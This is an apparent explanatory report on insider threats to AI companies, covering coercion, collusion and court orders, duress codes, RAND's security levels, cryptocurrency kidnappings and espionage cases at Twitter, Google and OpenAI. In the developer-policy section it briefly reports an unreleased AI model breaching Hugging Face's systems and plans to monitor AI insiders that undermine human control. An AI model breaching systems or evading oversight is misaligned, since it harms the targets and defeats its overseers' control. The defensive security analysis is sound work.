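# Coercion, collusion and court orders: where technical safeguards for AI infrastructure stop

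## The three pressures and the safeguards they test

AI infrastructure is the chips, data centres, model weights, signing keys and logs that companies use to build and run AI systems. Companies protect it with locked rooms, passwords, devices that guard cryptographic keys, and rules that require two people to approve anything dangerous. All of these measures depend on insiders, people with authorised access who may work for the company, a supplier or a cloud provider. If someone threatens an insider, wins them over or serves them with a court order, the insider can hand over what the measures protect, even when the locks and passwords work perfectly.

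### What an insider can take or misuse

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, attract the most attention because whoever copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who has the weights can generate a thousand tokens (about 750 words) for an estimated half a cent or less. Thiergart, co-lead of a cross-industry task force on AI security, pointed out in the talk *Security* (2025) that a thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can remove the model's safety training.

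An insider can do serious damage without copying anything. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes two harms besides theft. An employee could sabotage research, for instance by poisoning the data that will train the next model. An employee could also use a model to develop a cyberattack or a biological weapon from inside the company, where versions without safety filters exist for testing.

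A signing key is a secret key that marks software or data as genuine, so that machines accept it. Anyone who misuses one can push altered software onto every machine that relies on it. Chips are worth stealing or borrowing because weights are useless without chips to run them. Someone who tampers with a chip may also be able to fake its attestation, the signed statement about its identity and software that lets others check it remotely. Logs record who accessed or changed what, so an insider who can edit them can hide the other abuses. Logs may also contain customers' conversations with a model, in which case reading them is itself harmful.

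### Coercion, collusion and legal compulsion

Coercion means making an insider act against their will by threatening them or someone close to them. The threat typically comes from criminals or a state's agents. Making such a threat is a crime almost everywhere, but that may be little help to the victim if the threat comes from another country.

Collusion is secret cooperation between people whom a control relies on to check one another. The insiders take part willingly, whether an outsider recruited and paid them, a manager pressured them, or they thought of it themselves. What they do is usually illegal and always breaches their duty under that control.

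Legal compulsion is a binding order by a court or government to hand something over, give help or keep silent. The insider's willingness hardly matters, because refusing breaks the law. The order may come with a gag order, which makes it illegal to disclose the original order's existence or demands.

Real cases do not fit neatly into these categories. An employee who takes money from a foreign intelligence service can be as willing as any colluder but have no accomplice at work. A government can coerce an engineer by threatening their parents in their home country. It can also invoke a statute that obliges its citizens to help, which is legal compulsion under its own law but may be espionage under the law of the country where the engineer works. Whether an act is lawful therefore often depends on which country's law applies.

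### The safeguards and what they assume about people

A duress code is a second password or signal that looks like compliance but raises an alarm, shows a decoy or locks the system. It works only if the person entering it is being coerced, remembers the code, dares to use it and can do so without the attacker noticing. If the code only raises an alarm, somebody must also respond in time. A duress code does not stop a bribed employee, who will enter the ordinary password, and showing a decoy to a court could be an offence.

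Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it. For example, one engineer asks to export a model's weights and another has to approve. A threshold scheme (k-of-n) uses cryptography to divide a key or approval among n people, any k of whom can use it together. Both arrangements assume that people judge independently and that at least one of those who must agree is honest and free to refuse. They are weak against a common cause, which is one event that defeats several safeguards at once, such as an order from an employer or court that all the approvers must obey.

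Key management covers how an organisation creates, stores, uses and destroys its cryptographic keys. It typically relies on a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant machine that uses a key on request without revealing it. An HSM stops a key holder (a person or company able to use or release a key) from taking a copy, but not from making an improper request. It therefore protects keys only if anyone allowed to make requests does so for legitimate reasons and can legally refuse demands to do otherwise. Organisations can also remove every spare route to a key, which leaves less for a blackmailer or a judge to demand, but they then lose the data permanently if they lose the key.

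### RAND's five security levels

AI companies and policymakers often describe the strength of such protections with the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that RAND proposed in 2024. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and catalogued 38 ways of attacking model weights, from unpatched software to military takeover. They sorted attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation. A system at each level can probably stop one more class of attacker than one at the level below.

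| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and hobbyist hackers | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have far less money but much more access |
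| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND first includes insiders in its threat model at SL3. It leaves them out at SL2 despite calling them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, so a company that stops at SL2 has a large gap in its protection. At SL3 the company reduces the number of people with access, makes them work through software that resists copying, requires several people to authorise sensitive actions and runs an insider-threat programme. SL4 adds occasional integrity tests of employees and vetting of investors. At SL5 nobody gets unsupervised access.

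At SL3, however, RAND used "insider" to mean only someone like a disgruntled employee, with valuable access but few resources. If an intelligence agency recruits, trains and pays an employee, that person has a state's resources as well as inside access, and so belongs with the attackers of SL4 or SL5. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible".

The scheme covers coercion rather thinly. RAND listed extortion among the attack routes, along with bribery, planted job candidates and leverage over the organisation. But its overview of the benchmarks includes physical protection for executives and for staff who handle sensitive material only at SL5. That is an odd place for it, because an attacker does not need a billion dollars to kidnap someone.

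Legal compulsion fits the levels even less well, because they measure headcount and budget, and a court needs neither. In its analysis of states, RAND mostly assumed a foreign government trying to copy the weights in secret. It warned that companies would have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations.

The experts agreed on SL1 and SL2 but much less on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offered the levels as a rough calibration, not a complete standard.

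The organisation has since extended the scheme from weights to know-how in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which covers the techniques and design tricks that make AI systems better. An employee can carry these out of the building in their head. The paper lists 44 attack routes, adding seduction, former employees and coaxing secrets out of people in conversation. The 20 experts consulted consistently ranked human intelligence (recruiting, pressuring or tricking people) as the most serious category. The panel was small, but its view matches the 2024 interviews, where concern about insiders was one of the few points of general agreement.

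RAND researchers also contributed to a broader agenda, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues. More than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society helped rank what the field should do next. Confidential computing, hardware that shields weights and data while a chip is using them, came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth. Personnel vetting is on the agenda but outside the top ten, so the ranking puts hardware against copying ahead of any work on the people who will operate it. The ranking calls for some caution because three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and the paper discloses that several recommendations match the company's services.

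Estimates of which security level companies have reached are mostly guesswork. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, but she stressed that nobody states this publicly. She also doubted that government security methods would work for the industry, arguing that US security clearances take too long, many of the engineers are not citizens, and strict compartmentalization would slow research more than companies could tolerate.

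### What developers promise about insiders

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has been the most explicit about insiders who work for a state, mainly by excluding them from its security standard. Its policy has included protections against theft called the ASL-3 Security Standard, which Anthropic judged by how well they worked against "non-state attackers". In May 2025 it amended a footnote to exclude "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" from the standard's scope. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

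Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The plans include a pledge to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. In the main text, Anthropic neither repeats nor withdraws the old exclusion.

The recommendations go much further. Anthropic argues that once AI can automate the work of top research teams, a developer should have security roughly at RAND's SL4, enough to stop even groups backed by a leading state from doing catastrophic harm with stolen weights. The developer should also prevent malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" from gaining any significant ability to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require controls on everyone up to the chief executive. A state's recruit inside the company would seem to fall under both demands, although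 Anthropic does not name the combination. Anthropic also writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own, except when it has a clear lead over its competitors. In that case, it promises to delay development if necessary until it can argue strongly, along the same lines, that it has contained the risk.

For that same stage of AI, Anthropic mostly plans monitoring on its own. It intends to collect logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and "concerning behavior by insiders", whether human or AI.

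OpenAI has published less on the subject. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, describes encryption, multi-party approval and detailed logging for unreleased weights. The safeguards it lists against insiders are screening and training for employees and contractors, monitoring for unusual activity, and isolated environments for running models. It does not address insiders who act for a state.

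OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its separate Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company was responding to risks from AI models rather than from spies. One unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) accordingly discusses strengthening the company's monitoring, alignment and containment. For Google DeepMind, Delaney and colleagues quote a passage on risky internal uses of AI, but it too concerns a model that undermines human control.

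Silence in a public document is weak evidence that a company has no defence. Detailed accounts of insider controls could help a malicious employee evade them, so Delaney and colleagues recommend sending them to regulators in a confidential annex. They also say that current industry practice in reporting on insider threats has gaps. California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to describe their safeguards and follow their own plans, but the laws set no minimum standard for what the plans contain. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company that says nothing about state-backed insiders has prepared for them.

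### Who acted, and why

Suppose an engineer asks for a copy of a model's weights. She presents her hardware token, a colleague approves the request, a security module decrypts the file, and the log records both names and the time. The log entry would look the same whether she needed the copy for a test, the two of them were selling it, someone was holding her son hostage, or a judge had ordered the company to produce it. Together, the token, approval and log can verify that authorised people acted, but not why they did.

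Monitoring for unusual behaviour gives indirect evidence of motive. It helps when a thief does something strange, but much less when copying weights is part of the thief's job. Of the three safeguards, only the duress code signals why someone is acting, and only if the person under threat decides to use it.

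## Duress codes and the kidnapping of cryptocurrency holders

The best-documented threats against key holders involve cryptocurrency, not AI. Whoever has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can send the money anywhere within minutes, and usually nobody can reverse the transfer, so an owner who keeps the key at home is an obvious target. Security specialists call this kind of coercion a wrench attack, because an attacker with a cheap wrench can force someone to reveal a password that no computer could guess.

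### The Balland kidnapping

In the early hours of 21 January 2025, kidnappers took David Balland and his partner from their home in central France. Balland is a co-founder of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys. According to the Paris prosecutor's statement in Sifted's *Ledger founder David Balland released after kidnapping in France* (2025), the kidnappers immediately separated the couple, then contacted another Ledger co-founder and demanded a large ransom in cryptocurrency. Police freed Balland the next day and he went to hospital. DL News' *Ledger co-founder kidnapped and freed in France* mentions a severed finger. Police found his partner a day later, tied up in a vehicle, according to NPR's *Kidnappers in France target cryptocurrency entrepreneurs for ransom* (2025). They made ten arrests.

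The kidnappers received part of the ransom. But the prosecutor said investigators had traced and frozen almost all of it, according to Bloomberg Law's *French Crypto Startup Co-Founder Freed After Kidnapping* (2025).

A duress code would probably have made no difference to the ransom demand, because the kidnappers made it to a colleague who was still free and could call the police without a secret signal. A quick rescue helped, as did investigators' ability to follow cryptocurrency from wallet to wallet.

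### Counting the attacks

CertiK, which sells security services to cryptocurrency companies, documented 72 verified attacks worldwide in 2025 in its *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report*, 75% more than in 2024. Its *Intel3D H1 2026 Wrench Attacks* (2026) lists 52 in the first half of 2026, up from 39 in the same months of 2025. The entire increase came in the first quarter, which had 35 attacks, while the second quarter had 17, the same as a year earlier.

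Most of the 2026 attacks happened in France, though counts of the attacks there vary widely. The figures below come from CertiK and from *France Is World's Most Dangerous Place For Bitcoiners* (Comben, 2026).

| Who counted | Period in 2026 | Attacks in France | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| French Interior Ministry | 1 January to mid-August | 90 | Kidnapping, extortion, threats and violent theft known to the authorities |
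| Laurent Nuñez, interior minister | First half | 77 | Physical incidents linked to cryptocurrency |
| Gart.io, a security firm | Year to date | 73 | Physical attacks |
| CertiK | First half | 33 | Public cases that it could verify |
| Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics firm | To mid-year | 30 | Publicly known violent incidents |

The counts differ even more for the United States, where Gart.io has tracked 66 attacks this year and CertiK verified four in the first half. France's official trend is also doubtful. Nuñez compared his count of 77 incidents with 45 in the first half of 2025, but his ministry told Comben that it had no statistics for 2025 because it only began recording these events on 1 January 2026.

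All the counts probably miss many attacks. Victims may fear retaliation or questions about tax, families sometimes pay privately, and police may record an attack as an ordinary robbery. France may also look worse than other countries partly because its cases get more press coverage, which makes them easier to verify. The money stolen is even harder to count. CertiK puts the "recorded exposure" for the first half of 2026 at $124.1 million, but that includes ransoms nobody paid and funds that authorities later froze. Chainalysis counts just over $30 million that attackers took, according to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026).

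Chainalysis also found that attackers are succeeding less often. Victims paid in 67% of attempts in 2024, 49% in 2025 and 26% in 2026 up to late June. Chainalysis attributes the fall to a wave of less selective attacks in France, so the fall is not good evidence that safeguards have improved. CertiK classifies its cases by method, place and loss, but not by the victim's safeguards. Its counts show that key holders face real violence, but not how often a duress code has helped one.

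### What a duress code can trigger

With a silent alarm, the door or account opens normally while the system sends a call for help. Many building alarms have this feature. For example, an employee whose usual code is 4795 might enter 4759 to alert the police.

A decoy gives the coercer something that looks real but is worth less, such as a wallet with a small balance or a server full of false records. Some cash machine designs combine an alarm with a lower withdrawal limit.

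A lock or wipe puts the data out of reach, temporarily or for good. Bandie's *pam_panic* is a tool of this kind for Linux computers. The user sets up a second password that, when entered, destroys the disk's key slots, the small areas holding the key that decrypts everything else. Without a backup of those slots, the owner loses the data too.

With an enforced delay, the system holds every large payment or sensitive export for a set time, perhaps two days, whether or not anyone is in danger. The victim therefore has no secret code to remember and nothing to hide from the coercer.

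### A coercer who knows about the code

The usual duress scheme has two passwords, a real one and a fake one. *Panic Passwords* (2008), by Clark and Hengartner of the University of Waterloo, explains how easily a coercer can beat it. In their model, Alice is the victim, Oscar is the coercer and Bob is the system she logs in to, which they assume is honest. Oscar knows how the scheme works but not Alice's passwords. He can watch her type, make her log in again with a different password, or make her write down every password she knows and then pick one at random himself.

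Whether the two-password scheme works depends on what Oscar wants. Suppose he forces Alice to let him into an office and must not set off an alarm. Entering both codes would certainly trigger it, so his best move is to have her write both down and choose one himself, which gives him a 50% chance of success. With nine duress codes and one real code, his chance would fall to 10%, but Alice would have to remember ten codes.

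In a robbery at a cash machine, by contrast, Oscar thinks he can escape before the police come, so an alarm does not deter him. But he wants unmarked banknotes, and the duress code produces marked ones. He makes Alice withdraw money twice with different codes. One of the codes has to be real, so he leaves with some unmarked notes and can separate them from the marked ones later.

Clark and Hengartner propose locking the account whenever someone enters two different valid codes within a set period. The lock must last longer than Oscar can wait, and it must work the same way whichever code came first. If the duress code alone locked the account, Oscar would know that Alice had used it and could punish her. He still has the same 50% chance of guessing which code to use. If he happens to know that Alice logged in normally an hour ago, and the next code she enters locks the account, he can also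 tell that she has given him the duress code.

Locking an account does not stop a coercer with unlimited time, such as an employer who wants to control how an employee votes online. He can wait for the account to unlock and keep demanding passwords until the employee runs out of fake ones. Clark and Hengartner therefore propose a password of five dictionary words, where any other five dictionary words signal duress. A dictionary of about 25,000 words gives roughly 2⁷³ combinations. The system rejects any entry containing a non-word, which Clark and Hengartner expect to catch many typing mistakes, though they base this only on intuition.

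Decoy data is the hardest to get right. Oscar can demand several passwords and compare what they reveal, so Bob would need an endless supply of convincing fakes. Clark and Hengartner left a general solution to future work. They did not test any of their schemes on people, under duress or otherwise, and called for user studies.

### Whether help arrives before the coercer can check

A duress code helps when the coercer cannot check the result before help arrives. A silent alarm gives the coercer real access to the system, so help must also arrive before he has finished. A decoy has to fool the coercer until the victim is out of his reach. A lock or wipe can protect the data even if the coercer notices it immediately, but it does not protect the victim.

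Cryptocurrency is a difficult test for duress codes because the coercer can watch the payment arrive in his own wallet. He may also know roughly how much the victim owns, in which case a decoy wallet with a small balance won't fool him. The Block describes allegations that a French tax official stole and sold files containing wealthy holders' names, addresses, holdings and tax records. Chainalysis considers a data leak the most likely cause of the French attacks, although Lider's *Kripto napadi u Francuskoj* notes that nobody has proved a direct causal link.

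Silent alarms look more promising because some attacks last for hours. In April 2026, armed intruders in north-west France tied up a mother, her two children and two grandparents for hours and forced a transfer of about $820,000. An alarm at the start could have brought police before the transfer. But police would have arrived at a house with five hostages and armed men inside, so the response would have needed as much planning as the duress code.

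In over 40% of the French cases that Chainalysis examined, attackers targeted relatives or acquaintances instead of the holder, which is another way around the alarm. If attackers are holding a key holder's daughter somewhere else while he is at work, an alarm from his computer sends the police to his workplace instead of to her.

### Copying weights and signing an update

None of these attacks was on an AI company, so their application to AI is inferred. If kidnappers forced an engineer to copy a model's weights, the large file would take time to transfer, and a silent alarm would give her colleagues a chance to cut the connection. That would work only if someone was watching at the time and had the authority to act. Once a complete copy is outside the company, an alarm may help the police find the kidnappers, but it cannot undo the theft.

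A decoy could work better for an AI model than it does for cryptocurrency. The system might export an older or deliberately damaged model, and the kidnappers would need suitable chips and perhaps hours or days to compare its answers with those of the public product. But they can hold the engineer until an accomplice has finished testing, so the decoy may delay the discovery without freeing her. A wipe code makes little sense, since the company will have other copies. If the code destroyed those too, any disgruntled employee could use it for sabotage.

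Now suppose the coercers want her to sign a malicious software update. They can probably obtain the public key that machines use to recognise genuine updates, and with it they can check her signature on a laptop in less than a second, so a fake one would be useless. The system would do better to produce a real signature, raise a silent alarm and hold the update back before machines install it. This works only if every update has to pass through the company's own release system and wait there, because otherwise the coercers could take the signed file straight to the target machine.

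The two cases also differ in what the company can repair. Investigators were able to freeze most of the Balland ransom, and a company can instruct its machines to stop accepting a misused signing key, although machines that are offline or already compromised may not receive the instruction. A company has no comparable way to freeze a stolen copy of model weights, so the safeguard has to work before the copy leaves.

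It is unclear whether any AI company has disclosed using duress codes. OpenAI's published list of safeguards against insiders does not include them, but a company may prefer to keep them secret. Relying on that secrecy would be unwise, because a former employee could tell a coercer how the system works.

### False alarms, forgotten codes and danger to the victim

A code that is easy to enter under threat is also easy to enter by mistake. Clark and Hengartner describe a scheme, reportedly used by some US government agencies, in which the correct password with a wrong PIN signals duress. Anyone who mistypes the PIN therefore sends a false alarm. If there is a false alarm every week, guards will start to assume that every alarm is a typing error. If the code wipes the data instead of raising an alarm, a single typing error can destroy it.

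People also forget codes they never use, and a duress code may go unused for a whole career. Regular drills would help, but an easy password reset would be unsafe because the coercer could force the victim to request one and avoid the duress code. For serious uses, Clark and Hengartner see no alternative to resetting codes in person, somewhere free from coercion.

A duress code fails worst when it gets the victim hurt. A kidnapper who discovers an alarm or an empty decoy may retaliate, and a wipe destroys the only thing the victim could trade for her safety. Even a victim who cooperates is at risk. Clark and Hengartner's schemes generally stop a user from proving that she has entered her real password. This makes buying votes unreliable in elections, but a hostage may badly need that proof, because a captor who has heard of duress codes may keep hurting her after she has told him the truth.

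A wipe code works the same way in a lawful police search as in a robbery, but destroying evidence is a crime in many countries. Someone who enters a wipe code during a lawful search may therefore be in much more trouble than someone who refuses to give a password, even where refusing is legal. The law may also treat fingerprints differently from passwords. *On Deniability and Duress*, which argues in favour of duress codes, discusses a Minnesota court's ruling that police could take a suspect's fingerprint to unlock a device without violating the constitutional protection against self-incrimination. A company should at least get legal advice before installing a wipe code and tell its staff when they must not use it.

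### Delays and remote co-signers

Defenders of technical controls can answer much of this by arguing that a person under threat should not be able to hand over anything valuable alone. CertiK recommends withdrawal delays, spending limits and co-signers in different places, an arrangement that can use a threshold scheme. It also recommends code words for families and an emergency freeze that does not depend on the person under threat. CertiK sells security advice, so it benefits if the problem sounds solvable, but its reasoning is sound. If a large transfer takes two days and needs someone in another city, an attacker can't get the money quickly by seizing one person at home.

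The delay only deters attackers who know about it and believe that the victim cannot waive it. Some will attack anyway. CertiK notes that organisers may accept many failures when one success could pay millions, particularly if they can send disposable recruits to take the risks.

Kidnappers can also demand payment from remote co-signers. Balland's kidnappers demanded it from one of his co-founders. Most colleagues would understandably approve a transfer to save a friend's life. An organisation could take that decision away from them by making the delay impossible for anyone to shorten, but kidnappers who are able to wait may then hold the victim for longer. In April 2026, kidnappers in Malaysia held a South Korean man for four days until his family reportedly paid 3 million USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. Authorities later recovered 2.46 million USDT.

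At an AI company, a two-day wait before anyone can export model weights seems a minor inconvenience, since few people should need to export them urgently. A wait is harder to impose on software updates, because the company may need to fix a dangerous flaw the same day. It could allow emergency updates with approval from more people in more places, but this would give a coercer a strong reason to claim an emergency.

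Delays and alarms also depend on the coercion being brief and the victim wanting to be rescued. They offer much less protection against a government that can pressure an employee's family for months.

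## Employees accused of serving foreign states at Twitter, Google and OpenAI

A state that wants something from inside a technology company can threaten an employee, pay them, offer them a job or appeal to their patriotism. US prosecutors have linked employees of Twitter, Google and OpenAI to foreign governments. In all three cases, prosecutors described inducements and ambitions, and so far nobody has publicly alleged a threat.

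### Twitter and the accounts of Saudi dissidents

In November 2019, prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, with secretly working for Saudi Arabia. They also charged Ahmed Almutairi, a Saudi marketer who allegedly acted as the go-between. Both employees could look up users' private details with Twitter's internal tools.

The Slovenian broadcaster RTV SLO's *ZDA nekdanja zaposlena pri Twitterju obtožujejo vohunjenja za Savdsko Arabijo* describes US allegations that two former Twitter employees, Abouammo and Alzabarah, spied for Saudi Arabia. In early 2015 Abouammo, a US citizen, repeatedly opened the account of a prominent critic of the Saudi royal family, and at some point he could see the critic's email address and phone number. Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, obtained data from more than 6,000 accounts. Abouammo allegedly received over $300,000 and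 a Hublot watch worth about $35,000. It is unclear what, if anything, Alzabarah received. The Washington Post identified the Saudi official who recruited them as Bader al-Asaker, a close adviser to Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman.

Twitter discovered Alzabarah's unauthorised access in late 2015, confronted him and put him on leave. He promptly left the country with his family and was reportedly in Saudi Arabia when he was charged four years later.

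Abouammo stayed in the United States, where a San Francisco jury convicted him in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other charges. A judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. In December 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to hear his appeal only on whether prosecutors could try him in San Francisco for falsifying a record in Seattle.

### Google and Linwei Ding

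Ding, a Chinese citizen and US permanent resident, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. His job gave him access to confidential designs for the data centres where Google trains large AI models. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded files to his personal Google Cloud account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's custom AI chips, its networking cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Counts of the pages he took vary widely. Prosecutors presented evidence at trial on more than 2,000 confidential pages, while Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports about 14,000 pages, 105 of which contained trade secrets.

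Ding seems to have wanted to run a company. After the uploads began, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own firm, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document on Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He also applied to a Chinese government programme that recruits technical talent. He did not tell Google about either company. While he was in China, an intern scanned his badge to make him appear to be at the office, and the door system could not check who was holding it.

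Google took more than 18 months to notice Ding's uploads. According to the 2024 indictment, it detected an upload to a second personal account in December 2023, and Ding told an investigator that he had made it to keep a record of his own work. He signed a statement that he had deleted any Google material he held. Google found the earlier uploads only after learning that he had pitched Zhisuan, as its chief executive, to investors in Beijing.

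In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The Indian Express's *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) quotes an FBI official calling it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Less than seven months later, in August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, while he was taking the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. He applied to the talent programme after taking the files, in the second half of 2023.

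Chhabria rejected the part of the case that would support a claim of Chinese state espionage at an AI company, but the theft convictions stand. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, roughly double the top of the recommended range. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, which consists of five Chinese entities according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

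### OpenAI and Abdulrahman Alfozan

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room. Executives used the room to hold leadership meetings and brief government officials, according to the L.A. Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said it used its own AI to trace the device to an employee. Federal agents arrested Alfozan, a Saudi engineer and US permanent resident who had joined the company in July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with illegally intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

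Other evidence came from ordinary security work. Dnews' *Υπάλληλος της ΑΙ κατηγορείται ότι «φύτεψε» συσκευή καταγραφής σε αίθουσα συνεδριάσεων*, a Greek report based on the BBC's, describes CCTV footage that prosecutors use to connect Alfozan to the room. They say he returned on 5 October to check the device. The same day, OpenAI's staff opened a bag he had left elsewhere in the building and allegedly found his identity card and a similar recorder.

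Prosecutors say they have since found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings. They also describe AI-generated transcripts and a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a partnership with another company, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Authorities say the recorder was installed on about 28 September, but the meetings took place throughout the month. If both claims are right, somebody was recording for weeks before the search that found the device. OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

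The reported evidence of a Saudi connection consists mostly of Alfozan's contacts and the questions he asked an OpenAI tool. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI productivity tool, about OpenAI's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and that he was allegedly in contact with the minister. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), relaying WIRED, describes messages from a member of the Saudi royal family who was allegedly recruiting him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. In May, the royal told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he allegedly replied "100", meaning he agreed.

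His lawyers deny that he has covert ties to the Saudi government and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. Prosecutors have not charged him with spying, and in November they told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. They later said they had found trade-secret material on his computer. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond on 24 November, saying that, for now, "there is no spy story", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a hearing on the request was set for 3 December. The trial is scheduled for 20 January 2027, but the defence plans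 to ask for a delay.

### Money, ambition, loyalty and threats

Abouammo appears to have been motivated by money and Ding by ambition. If prosecutors are reading the royal's messages correctly, Alfozan received a job offer and an appeal to national loyalty, but neither has been proved to have any connection to the recorder. The public allegations against the four do not include coercion in the strict sense.

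Prosecutors allege that Alfozan's wife and infant son left for Saudi Arabia in October with business-class tickets that a Saudi military official had bought, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Nobody has alleged that the family was in danger, though a government can coerce a man by threatening family on its territory. Prosecutors cited Alfozan's Saudi ties to argue that he might flee. The tickets may simply have been help for a citizen's family.

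Governments do pressure people abroad. The Independent's *Arrest of Saudi for lying to FBI shows kingdom’s reach in US* describes a 2022 complaint that pointed to a wider investigation into online harassment of Saudi dissidents in the United States and their relatives. The targets were critics, not employees with access to something valuable. Anthropic warned investors in a filing before its stock market listing in November 2026 that state-backed actors could pressure its staff, but companies list many risks in such filings that have never happened to them.

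Few cases of coercion would probably become public even if it were common. An employee who gives in to a threat has reason to keep quiet, and a defendant may accept a longer sentence rather than anger the government that rules where his parents live. But defendants also have a reason to mention threats, which can be a legal defence or at least grounds for leniency. Ding's lawyers instead argued that many Google employees could see the documents and that nobody had shown he had sold them, which is slight evidence against coercion in his case. Nobody knows how often states coerce insiders at AI companies, and three prosecutions are no basis for an estimate.

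### No moment to enter a duress code

Someone can pressure an employee through her relatives without being present when she logs in. Suppose a police officer visits an engineer's parents abroad and asks how their daughter is doing in California. A month later, a friendly man offers to sort out her brother's passport and asks her who runs the chip team. She tells him. By the time he asks for a file, she has been doing him favours for half a year, and she copies it alone at her desk, with her usual password.

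She could have entered a duress code that day, or any day in the previous six months. But the people in danger live where neither the company's guards nor the American police can protect them, and they may suffer if the man finds out she raised an alarm. An alarm is also a poor way to begin explaining a long story in which she has already broken the rules.

Duress codes, which alert the employer, may not help against blackmail. The blackmailer usually holds a secret, such as an affair, a debt or an earlier leak, and the victim may be trying to keep it from the employer. Someone who is copying files to avoid an investigation is unlikely to use a code that would start one.

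### Vetting, and the case against screening by nationality

Vetting at hiring would have missed much of what mattered in these cases. Ding's talks with Rongshu began about three years after he joined Google. Alfozan's ties to Saudi Arabia were public, since the Saudi press had celebrated him and he hosted a round table that the communications minister attended. OpenAI was meeting Saudi officials itself, and a company doing so might reasonably see such contacts as useful.

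Companies can repeat the checks and ask about outside jobs, debts and foreign contacts. Ding would presumably have lied, since he was already hiding two companies. But a false answer can be easier to act on than a vague suspicion, and someone could have compared his with Zhisuan's pitch to investors.

Screening by nationality is cruder. A ban on foreign citizens would have kept out Alzabarah, Ding and Alfozan, but not Abouammo. It would also have excluded a large share of the people who build AI systems, almost all of whom have done nothing wrong. US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. A state can also pay people who have no family connection to it, or send applicants with invented backgrounds. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities have applied for its jobs, and such applicants may be able to fake their nationality too.

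The better argument for considering employees' origins is that an authoritarian government can pressure them through relatives within its reach. That is a reason to ask everyone in a sensitive job about anything that could be used to pressure them, and to offer help to those at risk. Immigrants will still face more follow-up questions. If they are denied promotions because of their answers, they will learn not to mention their relatives.

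### Reporting an approach

The engineer in the example had several chances to ask for help before she did anything wrong. She might have taken one if she had known whom to call and what would happen next. Under a workable arrangement, her employer would give her a contact outside her management line, let her report a vague worry, and promise that she wouldn't lose her job for reporting early. That promise matters even more if her right to stay in the country depends on the job.

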